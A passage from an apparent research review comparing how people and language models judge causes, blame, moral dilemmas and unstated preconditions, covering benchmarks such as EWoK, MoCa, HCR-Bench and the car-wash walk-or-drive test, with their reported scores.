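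Studdiford and Lupyan allow that people can use abstract causal models, and point out that someone who makes the compass mistake can stop, think again and see that it was wrong. Psychologists distinguish competence, what a person is able to work out, from performance, what the person does on a given occasion. The mistakes recur, which suggests they are more than momentary lapses, but people may still know the rule and regularly fail to use it. The distinction may matter little for predicting everyday judgments, because someone who quickly decides that a neighbour broke a glass is acting on the causal belief they have at that moment, even if they would give it up after more thought.

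The same distinction applies to models. In *Elements of World Knowledge (EWOK)*, Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues (2024) tested 20 open models by asking them to rate how plausible descriptions were and by measuring the probabilities they gave to the words. Nearly all did better when judged by word probabilities. MPT-7B scored only 2% on the ratings when ties earned no credit, because it usually gave the same rating to everything. Its word probabilities still contained useful information about which descriptions made sense.

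### Other comparisons of people and models

EWoK has 4,374 problems in 11 areas, from friendship to physical forces, and its design makes it difficult to succeed by preferring familiar sentences. For example, Ali is facing a piano and turns either left (C1) or right (C2). Afterwards, the piano is either to the right of Ali (T1) or to the left (T2). For full credit, a model must match both pairs:

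P(T1 given C1) > P(T1 given C2) and P(T2 given C2) > P(T2 given C1)

The best model, falcon-40b-instruct, scored 80%, while people scored 95%. The models did best on social interactions and worst on spatial relations, where they averaged 62% and people scored 96%. Changing details such as names and objects moved some models' scores by as much as 7 points, compared with 2 points for people. The models also did better when the matching sentences used related words, but this made little difference to people's scores. The models appear to have relied on superficial cues that people ignored.

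People still made some mistakes. In one problem, a bakery is north of Chao, who then turns around, and participants often found it plausible that the bakery was now to the south. Ivanova and colleagues therefore kept the correct answers, not people's ratings, as their standard.

People scored 95% on EWoK but only 71% in Studdiford and Lupyan's study. The scores aren't directly comparable, because EWoK gives half credit for matching one of the two pairs and excluded participants who disagreed strongly with the others. Studdiford and Lupyan also chose many problems in which the obvious association is misleading. Neither score measures how well people understand causes in general.

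A test of word meanings gives better evidence that people and models can share a causal structure. Musker and Pavlick (2024), in *Testing Causal Models of Word Meaning in LLMs*, used stories from a 2004 psychology experiment about mops, pencils and whistles. In one, Jane makes an object for wiping up water by attaching thick cloth to a stick, and John later uses it on a spill. The theory behind the experiment has two causal chains:

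- the maker's purpose → the object's structure → the result
- the user's goal → the user's action → the result

If the story already describes the object's structure, the maker's purpose should hardly affect whether the spill gets wiped up, and the user's goal should matter little once the action is known. In other versions of the story, one of these four things is wrong. For example, the stick has plastic bags on it instead of cloth. The table shows how much each change lowered 1-to-7 ratings of how likely the object was to have done its job.

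| What is wrong in the story | People | GPT-4 | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maker's purpose | 0.4 | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| The object's structure | 3.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| The user's goal | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| The user's action | 3.6 | 3.7 | 4.7 |

GPT-4's ratings closely followed people's. GPT-3 gave more weight to why Jane made the mop than to what she made it from, although it could use the word "mop" correctly. Falcon-40B, which EWoK's top scorer was based on, didn't clearly show the human pattern either. The test covers only three objects, and Musker and Pavlick hesitate to conclude from the answers alone that GPT-4 processes the stories as people do. But GPT-4 and people agree here by getting the causal structure right rather than by making the same mistake.

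Models did much worse when they had to judge causes from pictures. *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models* (Schulze Buschoff, Akata and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on physical and causal judgment. In one experiment, the models saw a tower of blocks and rated how responsible one block was for keeping the others up. Claude 3 Opus and Fuyu always answered 100, two other models always answered 50, and GPT-4V's ratings explained only about 3% of the variation in people's ratings.

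In another experiment, models saw pictures of two colliding balls and had to judge whether the second would have gone through a gate if the first had not been there, as in Gerstenberg and Tenenbaum's example. GPT-4V gave the same answer every time. But most of the models also had trouble saying which way the balls were moving, even though arrows in the pictures showed the direction. Their failures may come from misreading the pictures rather than from a lack of causal knowledge. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are a poor guide to what current models can do.

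### More accurate but less like people

The earlier workshop paper *Contextual Effects in LLM and Human Causal Reasoning* reported that people were far more accurate than language models at everyday causal problems, although both were sensitive to the same superficial details. The best models have since become more accurate than people on such problems. Studdiford and Lupyan found that DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 were less like people because they avoided mistakes people often made.

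Some of this follows arithmetically from people's error rates. A model that matched the answer key on every problem would agree with a randomly chosen person only 71% of the time, and with 31% of people on the soup problem. Its answers would also not help predict which problems people find hard, because it would never get any wrong.

Most of the newer models in the collider experiments also followed the rules of probability more closely than the students did. Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, describe the same trend in reading. As language models have become better at predicting the next word, they have become less useful for explaining how people read, because they now predict words much better than human readers can. Oh and Linzen recommend giving models more human-like memory if the aim is to study people.

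An accurate model may still resemble people in some ways. DeepSeek-R1 usually answered correctly, but it wrote longer reasoning for the problems that people found harder. A model also doesn't have to make people's mistakes to predict them. An assistant settling a dispute over a broken glass has to account for the fact that bumping the lamp didn't break the glass, and for the possibility that one of the people involved sincerely believes it did. Studdiford and Lupyan asked the models for the most likely answer, not for the answer most people would give. Asking GPT-5.2 both questions about the soup would show whether it can no longer predict people's answers or just answers differently itself.

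## Judgments of cause, blame and harm

To decide who was at fault for the broken glass, an assistant first has to work out what broke it, and for that it needs to know more than that bumps can knock things over. Philosophers distinguish type causation, a general link such as the one between smoking and lung cancer, from actual causation, a link between particular events, such as David's thirty years of smoking and his cancer. Blame usually depends on actual causation. In the explaining-away questions, people had to infer which causes were present. Even when people know everything that happened, they can disagree about which event was the cause.

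### When the outcome would have happened anyway

The colliding balls illustrated the simplest test of actual causation, the counterfactual or but-for test. Under this test, an event caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without the event. The test works when a fern dies because a neighbour forgot to water it, provided nothing else would have killed the fern.

The but-for test fails when another cause would have produced the same outcome. In a well-known example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. If either one had not thrown, the bottle would still have broken, so by the test neither of them caused it to break.

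Zhang, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning*, use a definition from Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl that handles this case. An event is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. There is some set of other facts (possibly none) such that, if those facts stay as they were and the event is changed, the outcome doesn't happen.
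3. No smaller part of the event would be enough to meet condition 2.

The rocks follow three rules, where 1 means that something happens and 0 that it doesn't:

Suzy hits = Suzy throws

Billy hits = Billy throws × (1 − Suzy hits)

Bottle breaks = 1 if Suzy hits or Billy hits, and 0 otherwise

| Change to the story | Suzy hits | Billy hits | Bottle breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Suzy doesn't throw | 0 | 1 | 1 |
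| Suzy doesn't throw, and "Billy hits" stays at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Billy doesn't throw | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Billy's rock never actually hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw was an actual cause. Removing Billy's throw makes no difference, whichever facts we hold fixed. If both rocks had hit at the same moment, removing either throw alone would not save the bottle, but removing both would, so each throw would count as part of the cause.

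### Why people name the rule-breaker

A formal definition often identifies several causes where people pick out one. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *MoCa*, give the example of a merry-go-round horse that breaks under the weight of two children. Billy had climbed on although he wasn't allowed to, and people tend to say that Billy caused the horse to break. Billy also got on after Suzy, which may affect the answer, so a cleaner version would have them get on together:

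*A merry-go-round horse can hold one child. Suzy and Billy climb on together, and it breaks. The rules allowed only Suzy to ride.*

Changing the last "Suzy" to "Billy" changes only who broke a rule, but it should move most of the blame from Billy to Suzy. The children's weights stay the same, and in both versions the horse would have held if either child had stayed off.

People also tend to name unusual events as causes, but this depends on the causal structure. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) describes growing evidence that when two events were both necessary for an outcome, people name the unusual one, and when either would have been enough, they name the usual one. This may be because people imagine how things normally go. Suppose Suzy rides on 90% of days and Billy on 10%, independently of each other. The table shows how often each child's decision to ride would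 determine whether the horse breaks.

| Child | If it takes both children to break the horse | If either child is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Suzy, who usually rides | 10% of days, when Billy also rides | 90% of days, when Billy doesn't ride |
| Billy, who rarely rides | 90% of days, when Suzy also rides | 10% of days, when Suzy doesn't ride |

The same reasoning could apply to broken rules if people imagine that others normally obey the rules. Or people may assign blame first and let it shape their causal judgment, as some psychologists think.

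Language models sometimes miss this tendency. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) includes a story in which something happens only because Alice and Zoe are logged in to a computer at the same time, and Zoe's login broke company policy. People tend to say that Zoe caused the event and Alice didn't, but a model answered that Alice did. The instructions asked for the answer most people would give, so the model failed to predict people's judgment, though its answer was right by the but-for test because the event needed both logins.

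### The first large comparison

MoCa tested many such tendencies at once. Nie and colleagues collected 144 stories about causes and 62 moral dilemmas from 24 cognitive science papers. They asked 25 people a yes-or-no question about each, either whether someone or something caused an outcome or whether an action was permissible, for a total of 5,150 answers. Experts labelled each story and dilemma with the factors it contained, such as whether an event was unusual or a harm was avoidable.

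The researchers sorted people's answers into "yes", "no" and "ambiguous" (splits between 40% and 60%). Of the models tested, GPT-4 agreed with people most often, on 43.1% of the causal stories and 41.9% of the moral ones. Both scores are low. Always answering "no" would have scored 34.7% on the causal stories, and always answering "ambiguous" would have beaten GPT-4 on the moral ones, with 46.8%. GPT-4 looks better on the moral stories where people clearly leaned one way. For a random pair of these stories, one where people said "yes" and one where they said "no", the chance that GPT-4 favoured "yes" more strongly for the first was 0.74, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

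To find out what drove the answers, Nie and colleagues calculated the average marginal component effect of each factor:

effect = average share of "yes" answers with the factor − average share without it

Suppose 70% and 50% of people call the action permissible in two dilemmas where the harm would have happened anyway, and 40% and 20% do in two where the harm was avoidable. The averages are 60% and 30%, so the effect of inevitability is 0.3. Among the real stories, people were about 25 percentage points more likely to call an event a cause when it was abnormal (unusual or against a rule).

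Several models weighed the factors differently from people. In the table, text-davinci-003 is an OpenAI model from shortly before ChatGPT.

| Factor | People's tendency | Where models differed |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal event | More likely to call it a cause | text-davinci-003 did this more than people, and the smallest models didn't do it |
| Type of norm | Respond more to broken rules than to unusual events | text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT did the reverse |
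| Who benefits | More accepting of harm when the agent's own life is also at stake | text-davinci-003, ChatGPT and GPT-4 were more accepting when only others benefited |
| Personal force | Less accepting of direct force, such as a push | Only ChatGPT and GPT-4 shared this tendency |
| Means or side effect | More accepting of harm as a side effect | No model showed a clear preference |

Misreading the stories probably doesn't explain why the larger models disagree with people. Nie and colleagues asked GPT-4 to explain 20 answers on which it had disagreed with people, and it never got the facts of the story wrong. A much smaller model got them wrong in 11 of 20 cases.

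The models' moral answers also depended on how researchers asked. When Nie and colleagues gave models different personas, one model's agreement with people ranged from 18.5% to 37.1% on the moral stories, while another's ranged only from 37.2% to 42.7% on the causal stories. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' answers. They conclude that some earlier findings about models' moral views don't hold up.

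### Two judges who agree until a new case

Two judges can agree overall but weigh the facts differently. For example, one might call people a cause if they broke a rule or a promise, while the other might call them a cause if they acted rather than did nothing.

| What happened to the plant | Judge who looks for a broken rule | Judge who looks for an action |
|---|---|---|
| A guest ignores a "do not water" sign and drowns the cactus | Cause | Cause |
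| A stranger walks past a dry fern, which dies | Not a cause | Not a cause |
| A neighbour who promised to water the fern doesn't, and it dies | Cause | Not a cause |
| A guest opens a window with the owner's permission, and frost kills the fern | Not a cause | Cause |

The judges would agree every time on a test made up of cases like the guest with the cactus and the stranger. If 10% of the cases were instead like the neighbour and the open window, they would still agree 90% of the time. But they would give opposite answers in cases like the neighbour's, which are the kind where an owner might want advice.

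Component effects show the difference between the two judges only if the test separates the factors. With just the cactus and the stranger, both judges would have an effect of 1 for broken rules and 1 for actions, because the two factors always occur together. With equal numbers of all four combinations of the factors, one judge would have an effect of 1 for broken rules and 0 for actions, and the other would have the reverse. MoCa's stories came from experiments on different questions, so some factors may have occurred together, which would make the effects less reliable as measures of each factor's own influence.

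*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) compared people's and models' ratings of responsibility in a health-care story, on a five-point scale. For responsibility for a disease, people averaged 3.94, models that reason before answering averaged 3.91, and other models averaged 3.66. The close match between people and the reasoning models doesn't by itself establish that they weighed the same facts.

### Giving a model a theory of causation

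If a model weighs the factors differently from people, one remedy is to supply the weights. Zhang and colleagues built a procedure called HCR-Reasoner, which divides a causal question into three steps:

1. The model lists the events in the story and their order.
2. For each possible cause, the model decides whether it was an actual cause, whether it was necessary or sufficient, whether it broke a norm, and whether someone did it knowingly.
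3. A fixed set of rules turns those decisions into a "yes" or "no", sometimes after asking the model which of several causes was most responsible.

In another version of the oil story, the job is again Janet's alone, but Kate notices that Janet has forgotten and does nothing. Kate's omission was necessary for the breakdown but not sufficient, and it broke no norm. Under the rules it is still a cause, because Kate knowingly let the breakdown happen, and this matches the human answer.

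Zhang and colleagues tested the procedure on HCR-Bench, a set of 1,093 questions. They started with 133 stories that had human answers, added 30 questions about other events in some of them, and had GPT-4o write 930 variations. A model that always answered "yes" would score 53.8%.

| Model | Accuracy alone | With HCR-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 63.8% | 71.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.7% | 70.5% |
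| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.1% | 69.7% |
| GPT-4o | 58.7% | 68.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 62.7% | 64.8% |

Telling models to think step by step didn't reliably help. Four people who each answered 100 of the questions averaged 65.75%. The answer key records only the majority view, so their low score doesn't mean they reasoned badly. If people split 51% to 49% on a question, the 49% are marked wrong.

Models had the most trouble deciding which factors applied. They correctly identified more than 90% of the events, and the researchers had checked that the rules gave the right answer for every GPT-4o variation when the factors were correct. GPT-4's accuracy depended heavily on its judgments of whether an event passed the but-for test and much less on its judgments of whether the event was an actual cause, so it may have been relying on the test that fails for Suzy's rock. However, a model's accuracy in identifying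 the factors had no clear relationship to its overall score.

The check also gave HCR-Reasoner an advantage, because it ensured that the new questions fitted its rules. But HCR-Reasoner also raised GPT-4's score from 66.8% to 75.5% on the older set of human-labelled stories from which Zhang and colleagues had drawn theirs, which is better evidence that the rules capture something about people's judgments.

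### Doing harm and letting it happen

People often judge a harmful action more harshly than an equally harmful failure to act, a tendency called omission bias. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes four experiments on this bias by Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder. In the first, 285 people and four language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, responded to 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide. The models favoured inaction more strongly than the people did.

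Later experiments reworded the dilemmas and used everyday conflicts from Reddit. Most models also tended to answer "no" however the researchers phrased the question, so rewording it could reverse their advice. People didn't have this bias. The version of Meta's Llama 3.1 trained as a chatbot had both biases and the version without that training had neither, so the biases probably came from chatbot training rather than from the text the model had learned from.

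*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested the preference for inaction on 218 pairs of questions. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, which is lying in the road in severe pain. A friend who knows how to kill it humanely waits for the driver's approval in one question, and in the other is about to kill it unless the driver objects.

| "Will you have your friend kill the deer?" | "Will you stop your friend from killing it?" | What the answers imply |
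|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The deer should die quickly |
| No | Yes | The deer should live |
| No | No | Omission bias: do nothing, whatever happens to the deer |
| Yes | Yes | Action bias: intervene, whatever happens to the deer |

The share of pairs with omission bias ranged from 6.0% for GPT-4o to 55.0% for Gemma-3-12B, a small Google model. It was 17.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 11.9% for Grok 4.3. In all three families where the researchers compared two sizes, the larger model had less omission bias. A model with little omission bias could still be inconsistent, since Gemini 2.0 Flash showed omission bias in only 6.3% of pairs but action bias in 22.7%.

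These figures overstate how common the bias is, because Lee, Song and colleagues chose dilemmas on which a model gave conflicting answers when it argued from different moral philosophies. Eight models averaged 30% omission bias on those dilemmas, but about 17% on a random sample from the full collection. "No" also means doing nothing in both questions, so a model that simply prefers the word "no" would appear to have omission bias. Asking "Will you let your friend go ahead?" would help distinguish a preference for the word from a preference for doing nothing. And someone who believes the decision belongs to the friend could answer "no" twice on principle.

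Asking the eight models to think step by step cut their average omission bias from 30.0% to 14.0%. But it also raised their action bias from 6.2% to 14.3%, so only about half of the improvement came from more consistent answers. Asking them to give a tentative answer and then imagine the situation with the default reversed raised omission bias to 56.7%. Lee, Song and colleagues suggest that when a model chooses inaction early, the rest of its reasoning may serve to justify that choice.

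### Harm as a means and harm as a side effect

Many people think it is worse to use someone's death to achieve a goal than to cause the death as a side effect. In the "Switch" dilemma, someone diverts a runaway trolley from five people onto a track where it kills one. In "Transplant", a surgeon kills one person and uses the organs to save five others. The surgeon needs the victim to die, while the person at the switch would be glad if the victim escaped.

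*MoCa* found no clear sign of this distinction in models from 2023 or earlier. In *CORDA* (2026), newer models told to sacrifice one person to save five complied more readily in Switch than in Transplant. This resembles people's judgments, but the dilemmas also differ in how directly the agent harms the victim, so the models may have been avoiding a description that sounded violent. *CORDA* raises the possibility that apparent moral principles are a trained reaction to harm. A better test would keep the physical action the same and change only whether the plan requires the victim's death.

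Whether a side effect is good or bad also influences whether people judge it intentional. In a classic story, a company's vice president tells the chief executive that a new programme will increase profits but harm the environment. The chief executive doesn't care about the environment and approves the programme. Most people say the chief executive harmed the environment intentionally. But if the side effect is good, people usually say it was not intentional. Psychologists call this the Knobe effect, and *The Dual Process model* describes it as highly robust across scenarios, ages and personalities.

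*Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) had models rate from 0 to 10 how intentional the side effects were in 80 scenarios of this kind. In an earlier study, people gave bad side effects an average of 7.62 and good ones 4.47, a gap of 3.15. Models trained only to predict text showed almost no gap, while fine-tuned versions of the same models rated bad side effects as clearly more intentional than good ones. Fine-tuning therefore gave these models a human tendency, whereas chatbot training probably gave the models in Cheung and colleagues' experiments a stronger preference for inaction than people have.

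It is unclear whether models should share the Knobe effect. *The Dual Process model* considers it illogical to call the harm intentional, because the chief executive wasn't trying to cause it. But many people may use "intentionally" to include harm that someone knowingly accepts, and a model that didn't understand this could misread an accusation.

### Degrees of blame

Real disputes often involve several people who share the blame unequally. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 7,639 questions about responsibility and blame. In one story, a general orders an artillery strike on one of two abandoned buildings and lets a platoon leader choose which. The general doesn't know that workers are in building A. The platoon leader knows but chooses it anyway, and a soldier who also knows takes part in the strike. The model must rate each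 person's blame as none, low, medium or high.

Two psychology experts agreed on 86.8% of the original questions, and Yu and colleagues kept only those questions. The best model, Grok 4.3, gave the same rating as the experts on 58.0% of them, and its rankings of the people within each story had an average correlation of 0.627 with the experts' rankings. The models therefore agreed with the experts much less often than the experts had agreed with each other, even though the questions that divided the experts had been removed.

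Most models matched the experts' exact ratings more often for responsibility than for blame, but they ranked people more accurately by blame than by responsibility. As with words such as "likely", a model can get the order right and still assign different values.

Yu and colleagues also examined five small open models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, for signs that they used the same considerations as people. They trained probes to detect five facts about each person in a story: whether the person acted deliberately, acted freely, could have foreseen the harm, could have prevented it, and had a duty to prevent it. The probes were most accurate for deliberate action and duty, at close to 90% in the three largest models.

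The researchers then adjusted the models' internal activity to strengthen or weaken each fact. According to psychological theories of blame, strengthening any of the five should increase blame or responsibility, and weakening it should reduce them. For deliberate action and duty, adjustments at 60% and 80% of the way through the network had the expected effect in all five models. Adjustments in random directions worked less well. Results for foresight varied between models, and adjusting the ability to prevent the harm rarely had the expected effect.

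These small models therefore seem to use duty when they assign blame, as people did when they decided whether Kate's failure to add oil had caused the breakdown. The weak results for the ability to prevent harm are more worrying, because a model that ignored this ability might blame a neighbour for not watering the plants even if the owner had forgotten to leave a key.

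## Unstated preconditions in everyday questions

Many everyday requests depend on hidden constraints, which are unstated conditions that must hold for an action to achieve the speaker's goal. For example, a neighbour asked to water the plants can't do it without a key, which the owner may not think to mention. In February 2026, a question about a car wash became a popular test of whether language models take such conditions into account.

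### Walk or drive

According to Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, the test began when a Mastodon user called Kévin told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, then asked whether to walk or drive. All four recommended walking.

The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. The trip is the first link in a short causal chain:

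driving → the car is at the car wash → a clean car

Walking gets the owner to the car wash but leaves the car behind, so it can't be washed. The distance affects how much effort each option takes, but not whether walking can produce a clean car. For most other short trips, distance is the main consideration, and models have probably been trained on a great deal of text that recommends walking 50 metres.

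In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich asked 53 models whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash a car. On a single try, 11 chose driving, the correct answer. When he asked each model ten times, five chose driving every time, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 33 never did. Some models gave reasons for driving that were unrelated to needing the car there. Two from the search company Perplexity argued that walking burns calories, and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than a 50-metre drive.

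Of 10,000 people who answered the same question online, 71.5% correctly chose driving, and only seven of the 53 models did better. Some of the people who didn't choose driving may have clicked carelessly or imagined a different errand, such as going to book a wash.

The question is also now famous, so a model can answer it correctly by recalling the discussion. Perplexity's Sonar Pro chose taking the car, and its reasoning, published by Opper, the company that ran the test, includes the phrase "AI car wash test". A useful test needs many questions that are less familiar, including some where walking is the right answer.

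### Moving the car wash further away

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, study the problem at three levels, from the car-wash question itself to a large benchmark and then a smaller set of carefully matched pairs. A September 2026 revision of the paper begins with seven open models. For each prompt, the researchers calculated how strongly a model preferred "walk" to "drive" as its immediate answer:

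s = log P(walk) − log P(drive)

A positive score means that the model prefers walking. At a score of 2.2, for example, "walk" is nine times as likely as "drive".

With the car wash 100 metres away, six of the seven models preferred walking in all six phrasings of the question. Li and colleagues then varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. For comparison, they asked about going to a coffee shop, where nobody needs the car and the answer should depend on the distance. If a model treated the car's presence as a precondition, its score for the car wash should be negative and the same at every distance:

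s(car wash, d) = a negative constant

The scores instead followed the ones for the coffee shop, moved somewhat towards driving:

s(car wash, d) ≈ s(coffee shop, d) + a negative shift

| Model | Average shift | Shortest tested distance at which it prefers driving to the coffee shop | Shortest tested distance at which it prefers driving to the car wash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | −10.1 | 10 km | 1 km |
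| Qwen3-8B | −4.9 | 1 km | 200 m |
| Qwen3-14B | −7.1 | 3 km | 500 m |
| Qwen3-32B | −2.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | −2.4 | 3 km | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −2.0 | None up to 100 km | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −2.5 | 500 m | 10 m |

The purpose of the trip therefore did affect the models' answers, but as one more reason to drive, weighed against the short distance. The pattern was the same when the errand was filling the tank or replacing a flat tyre. In all 21 combinations of model and errand, the correlation between the two curves was at least 0.80.

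A perfectly flat line is a demanding standard. Someone who is 99% sure that the car has to come along, and otherwise thinks only about the distance, will lean a little more towards driving as the distance grows, but will never give walking more than a 1% chance, however close the car wash is. Six of the seven models preferred walking at short distances, so a small remaining doubt can't explain their answers. GPT-OSS-120B is harder to judge, because it preferred driving to the car wash even at 10 metres. It may have understood the precondition but been unsure of it, or its shift may have been large enough to outweigh a weak preference for walking.

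The scores also measure a model's answer before it has written any reasoning. That may be why GPT-OSS-20B favoured walking to a coffee shop 100 kilometres away. GPT-OSS-120B got the car wash question right in all six phrasings here but only once in ten tries in Wunderlich's test, so the way researchers obtain an answer can greatly affect the result.

Li and colleagues also tried to compare the influence of the distance with that of the goal by blanking out or rewording each phrase. Changing the distance moved the score more in 20 of 21 comparisons. In those 20, its effect was about 1 to 38 times as large as the goal's, depending heavily on the replacement, so they treat the result only as a rough ranking.

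Six of the models did better on two other errands. Asked whether to carry a large purchase home on foot, four of them chose the workable option at every distance. Five rejected a cheaper venue that couldn't provide the service, whatever its price. The scores on both errands still varied with distance or price, but the constraint usually shifted them enough to keep the answer right.

### Five kinds of constraint

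The second level is the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), which has 500 prompts. Each prompt combines a tempting cue, such as a short distance or a low price, with one of five kinds of constraint. Li and colleagues ran each prompt ten times on each of 14 models and used another language model to grade the answers. The table shows how often the models were right when the constraint applied.

| Constraint | Example | Average accuracy |
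|---|---|---|
| Presence | The car must be at the car wash | 61.5% |
| Procedural | The shop has already closed | 81.7% |
| Scope | A petrol station doesn't repair tyres | 83.9% |
| Capability | Nobody can carry a sofa home on foot | 91.0% |
| Validity | A car with a flat tyre isn't fit to drive | 93.3% |

The presence constraint was the hardest by 20 percentage points, with accuracy ranging from 29.4% for Meta's Llama 4 Scout to 91.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. One possible reason is that questions about the other constraints have more obvious cues. A sofa is obviously heavy and a flat tyre is obviously a problem, but nothing in the car-wash question suggests a problem with walking.

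The models were also inconsistent. They got 84.2% of individual answers right when a constraint applied, but got all ten answers right on only 69.3% of the questions.

On 19 scenarios that varied the strength of the cue, average accuracy rose from 70.0% with a strong cue to 84.3% with a weak one. Accuracy could have risen even if the models found the constraint no easier to notice. In the car-wash scenario, the weak cue puts the car wash about two miles away, which is a reason to drive even for someone who forgets that the car has to be there.

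HOB also has versions of its scenarios without the constraint, but most of them change much more than one fact. For example, the driver who needs a clean car before a road trip becomes someone collecting a birthday gift card from the car-wash counter. The two versions differ in length by ten words on average. A model could answer them differently because of the gift card or the birthday, rather than because the car no longer has to be there.

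### Changing one fact

For the third level, Li and colleagues built CORE-100, a set of 100 minimal pairs. In each pair, a constraint applies in only one version, and the two versions typically differ by about two words. For example, one version might be the question of whether to carry a sofa across the street or load it into a van, and the other would replace "sofa" with "cushion". The model has to choose one of two actions, so a simple program can read its answer.

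Trained annotators checked that the edit reversed the sensible choice. Five of them rated each version, and nobody saw both versions of a scenario in the same round. The researchers kept a pair only if at least four of the five preferred the constraint-respecting action when the constraint applied, and at least four preferred the other action when it didn't. Two more annotators had to agree that nothing else had changed.

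The researchers dropped many candidate scenarios. They cut 15, including HOB's own car-wash scenario, because the annotators' ratings still fell short after a rewrite. They cut others because the constraint was debatable. One assumed that a jeweller couldn't replace a watch battery, although many can, and another assumed that household bleach couldn't go into a swimming pool. CORE-100 therefore covers only clear constraints, while many constraints in ordinary life are less certain.

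To score a model, let pA be the share of its answers that respect the constraint when the constraint applies, and pR the share that do so when it doesn't. Selectivity is the difference between them, and balanced accuracy is the average of the model's accuracy on the two versions:

S = pA − pR

balanced accuracy = (pA + 1 − pR) / 2 = (1 + S) / 2

A model that always recommended driving would have pA = 1 and pR = 1. Its selectivity would be 0 and its balanced accuracy 50%, the same as for a model that always recommended walking. When the constraint applied, Llama 4 Scout respected it in 80% of answers, compared with 39% when the constraint didn't apply, so its selectivity was 0.80 − 0.39 = 0.41 and its balanced accuracy was 70.5%.

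| | pA | pR | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.993 | 0.117 | 0.876 |
| Human annotators | 0.965 | 0.098 | 0.867 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.964 | 0.121 | 0.843 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.993 | 0.167 | 0.826 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.184 | 0.816 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.987 | 0.192 | 0.795 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.940 | 0.226 | 0.714 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.901 | 0.249 | 0.652 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.874 | 0.237 | 0.637 |
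| GPT-5.4 | 0.916 | 0.306 | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.804 | 0.394 | 0.410 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as selective as the annotators, but the human figure is biased upward because it comes from the same ratings used to select the pairs. A pair was kept only if at least four in five annotators gave the expected answer to each version, so their selectivity couldn't have been below 0.6. They also rated revised versions of 40 scenarios they had already seen. New annotators would probably score lower, especially if they answered as quickly as Wunderlich's 10,000 participants may have.

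These results come from versions of the models available in July 2026, so newer models may do better.

### Errors in both directions

The usual way to test hidden constraints is to ask only questions in which one applies. That gives pA, which is higher than balanced accuracy for all ten models. The difference works out as:

pA − balanced accuracy = (pA + pR − 1) / 2

A model's accuracy on questions where the constraint applies (pA) is higher than its balanced accuracy whenever it chooses the constraint-respecting action more than half the time across both versions. GPT-5.4, for example, had a pA of 91.6% but a balanced accuracy of 80.5%. The difference ranged from about 4 to 11 percentage points across the ten models. The models' order also changed between pA and selectivity. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first on pA because it never missed a constraint that applied, but it ranked fourth on selectivity.

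The answers to each pair can reveal under-application, which is ignoring a constraint that holds, or over-application, which is acting on one that doesn't. Using each model's most frequent answer to each version gave 1,000 results. The models switched correctly in 720, chose the constraint-respecting action both times in 216, and ignored the constraint both times in 62. Over-application was more than three times as common as under-application, although the car-wash question had made models well known for under-application.

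Over-application was about equally common for all five kinds of constraint, but under-application occurred mainly with presence constraints. The models satisfied these in 73% of their answers, compared with 92% or more for every other kind. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro always satisfied them, while GPT-5.4 did so in 47% of its answers and Llama 4 Scout in only 28%. When the errand was to have new tyres fitted at a shop across the street, the models chose driving only 46% of the time on average.

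Under-application is a factual mistake, since nobody can have tyres fitted to a car that is still at home. Over-application is often closer to a disagreement. Someone who loads a cushion into a van will still get it across the street, so the answer key in such cases reflects what people prefer rather than what works. Over-application can still be a nuisance in an assistant, especially if the unnecessary precaution takes time or money.

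Models that miss a constraint can usually use it once somebody mentions it. Li and colleagues compared the effect of adding a clause that stated the constraint with that of adding an irrelevant clause of similar length. Stating the constraint raised accuracy by 16 percentage points more than the irrelevant clause for Llama 4 Scout, 12 for GPT-OSS-120B and 11 for Qwen3-32B. The other models gained at most 7 points, as most had little room to improve. The irrelevant clause alone made almost no difference, so the gains came from the content of the added clause.

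### Prompts that seem to fix the problem

If reminding the model of a precondition helps, a general instruction might get it to state the precondition itself. Jo tested this on the car-wash question with Claude Sonnet 4.5, running each prompt 20 times. Without instructions, the model never recommended driving. It recommended driving 85% of the time when it had to set out the situation, task, action and result, and 30% of the time when it was instead told that the user was at home with a car parked in the driveway.

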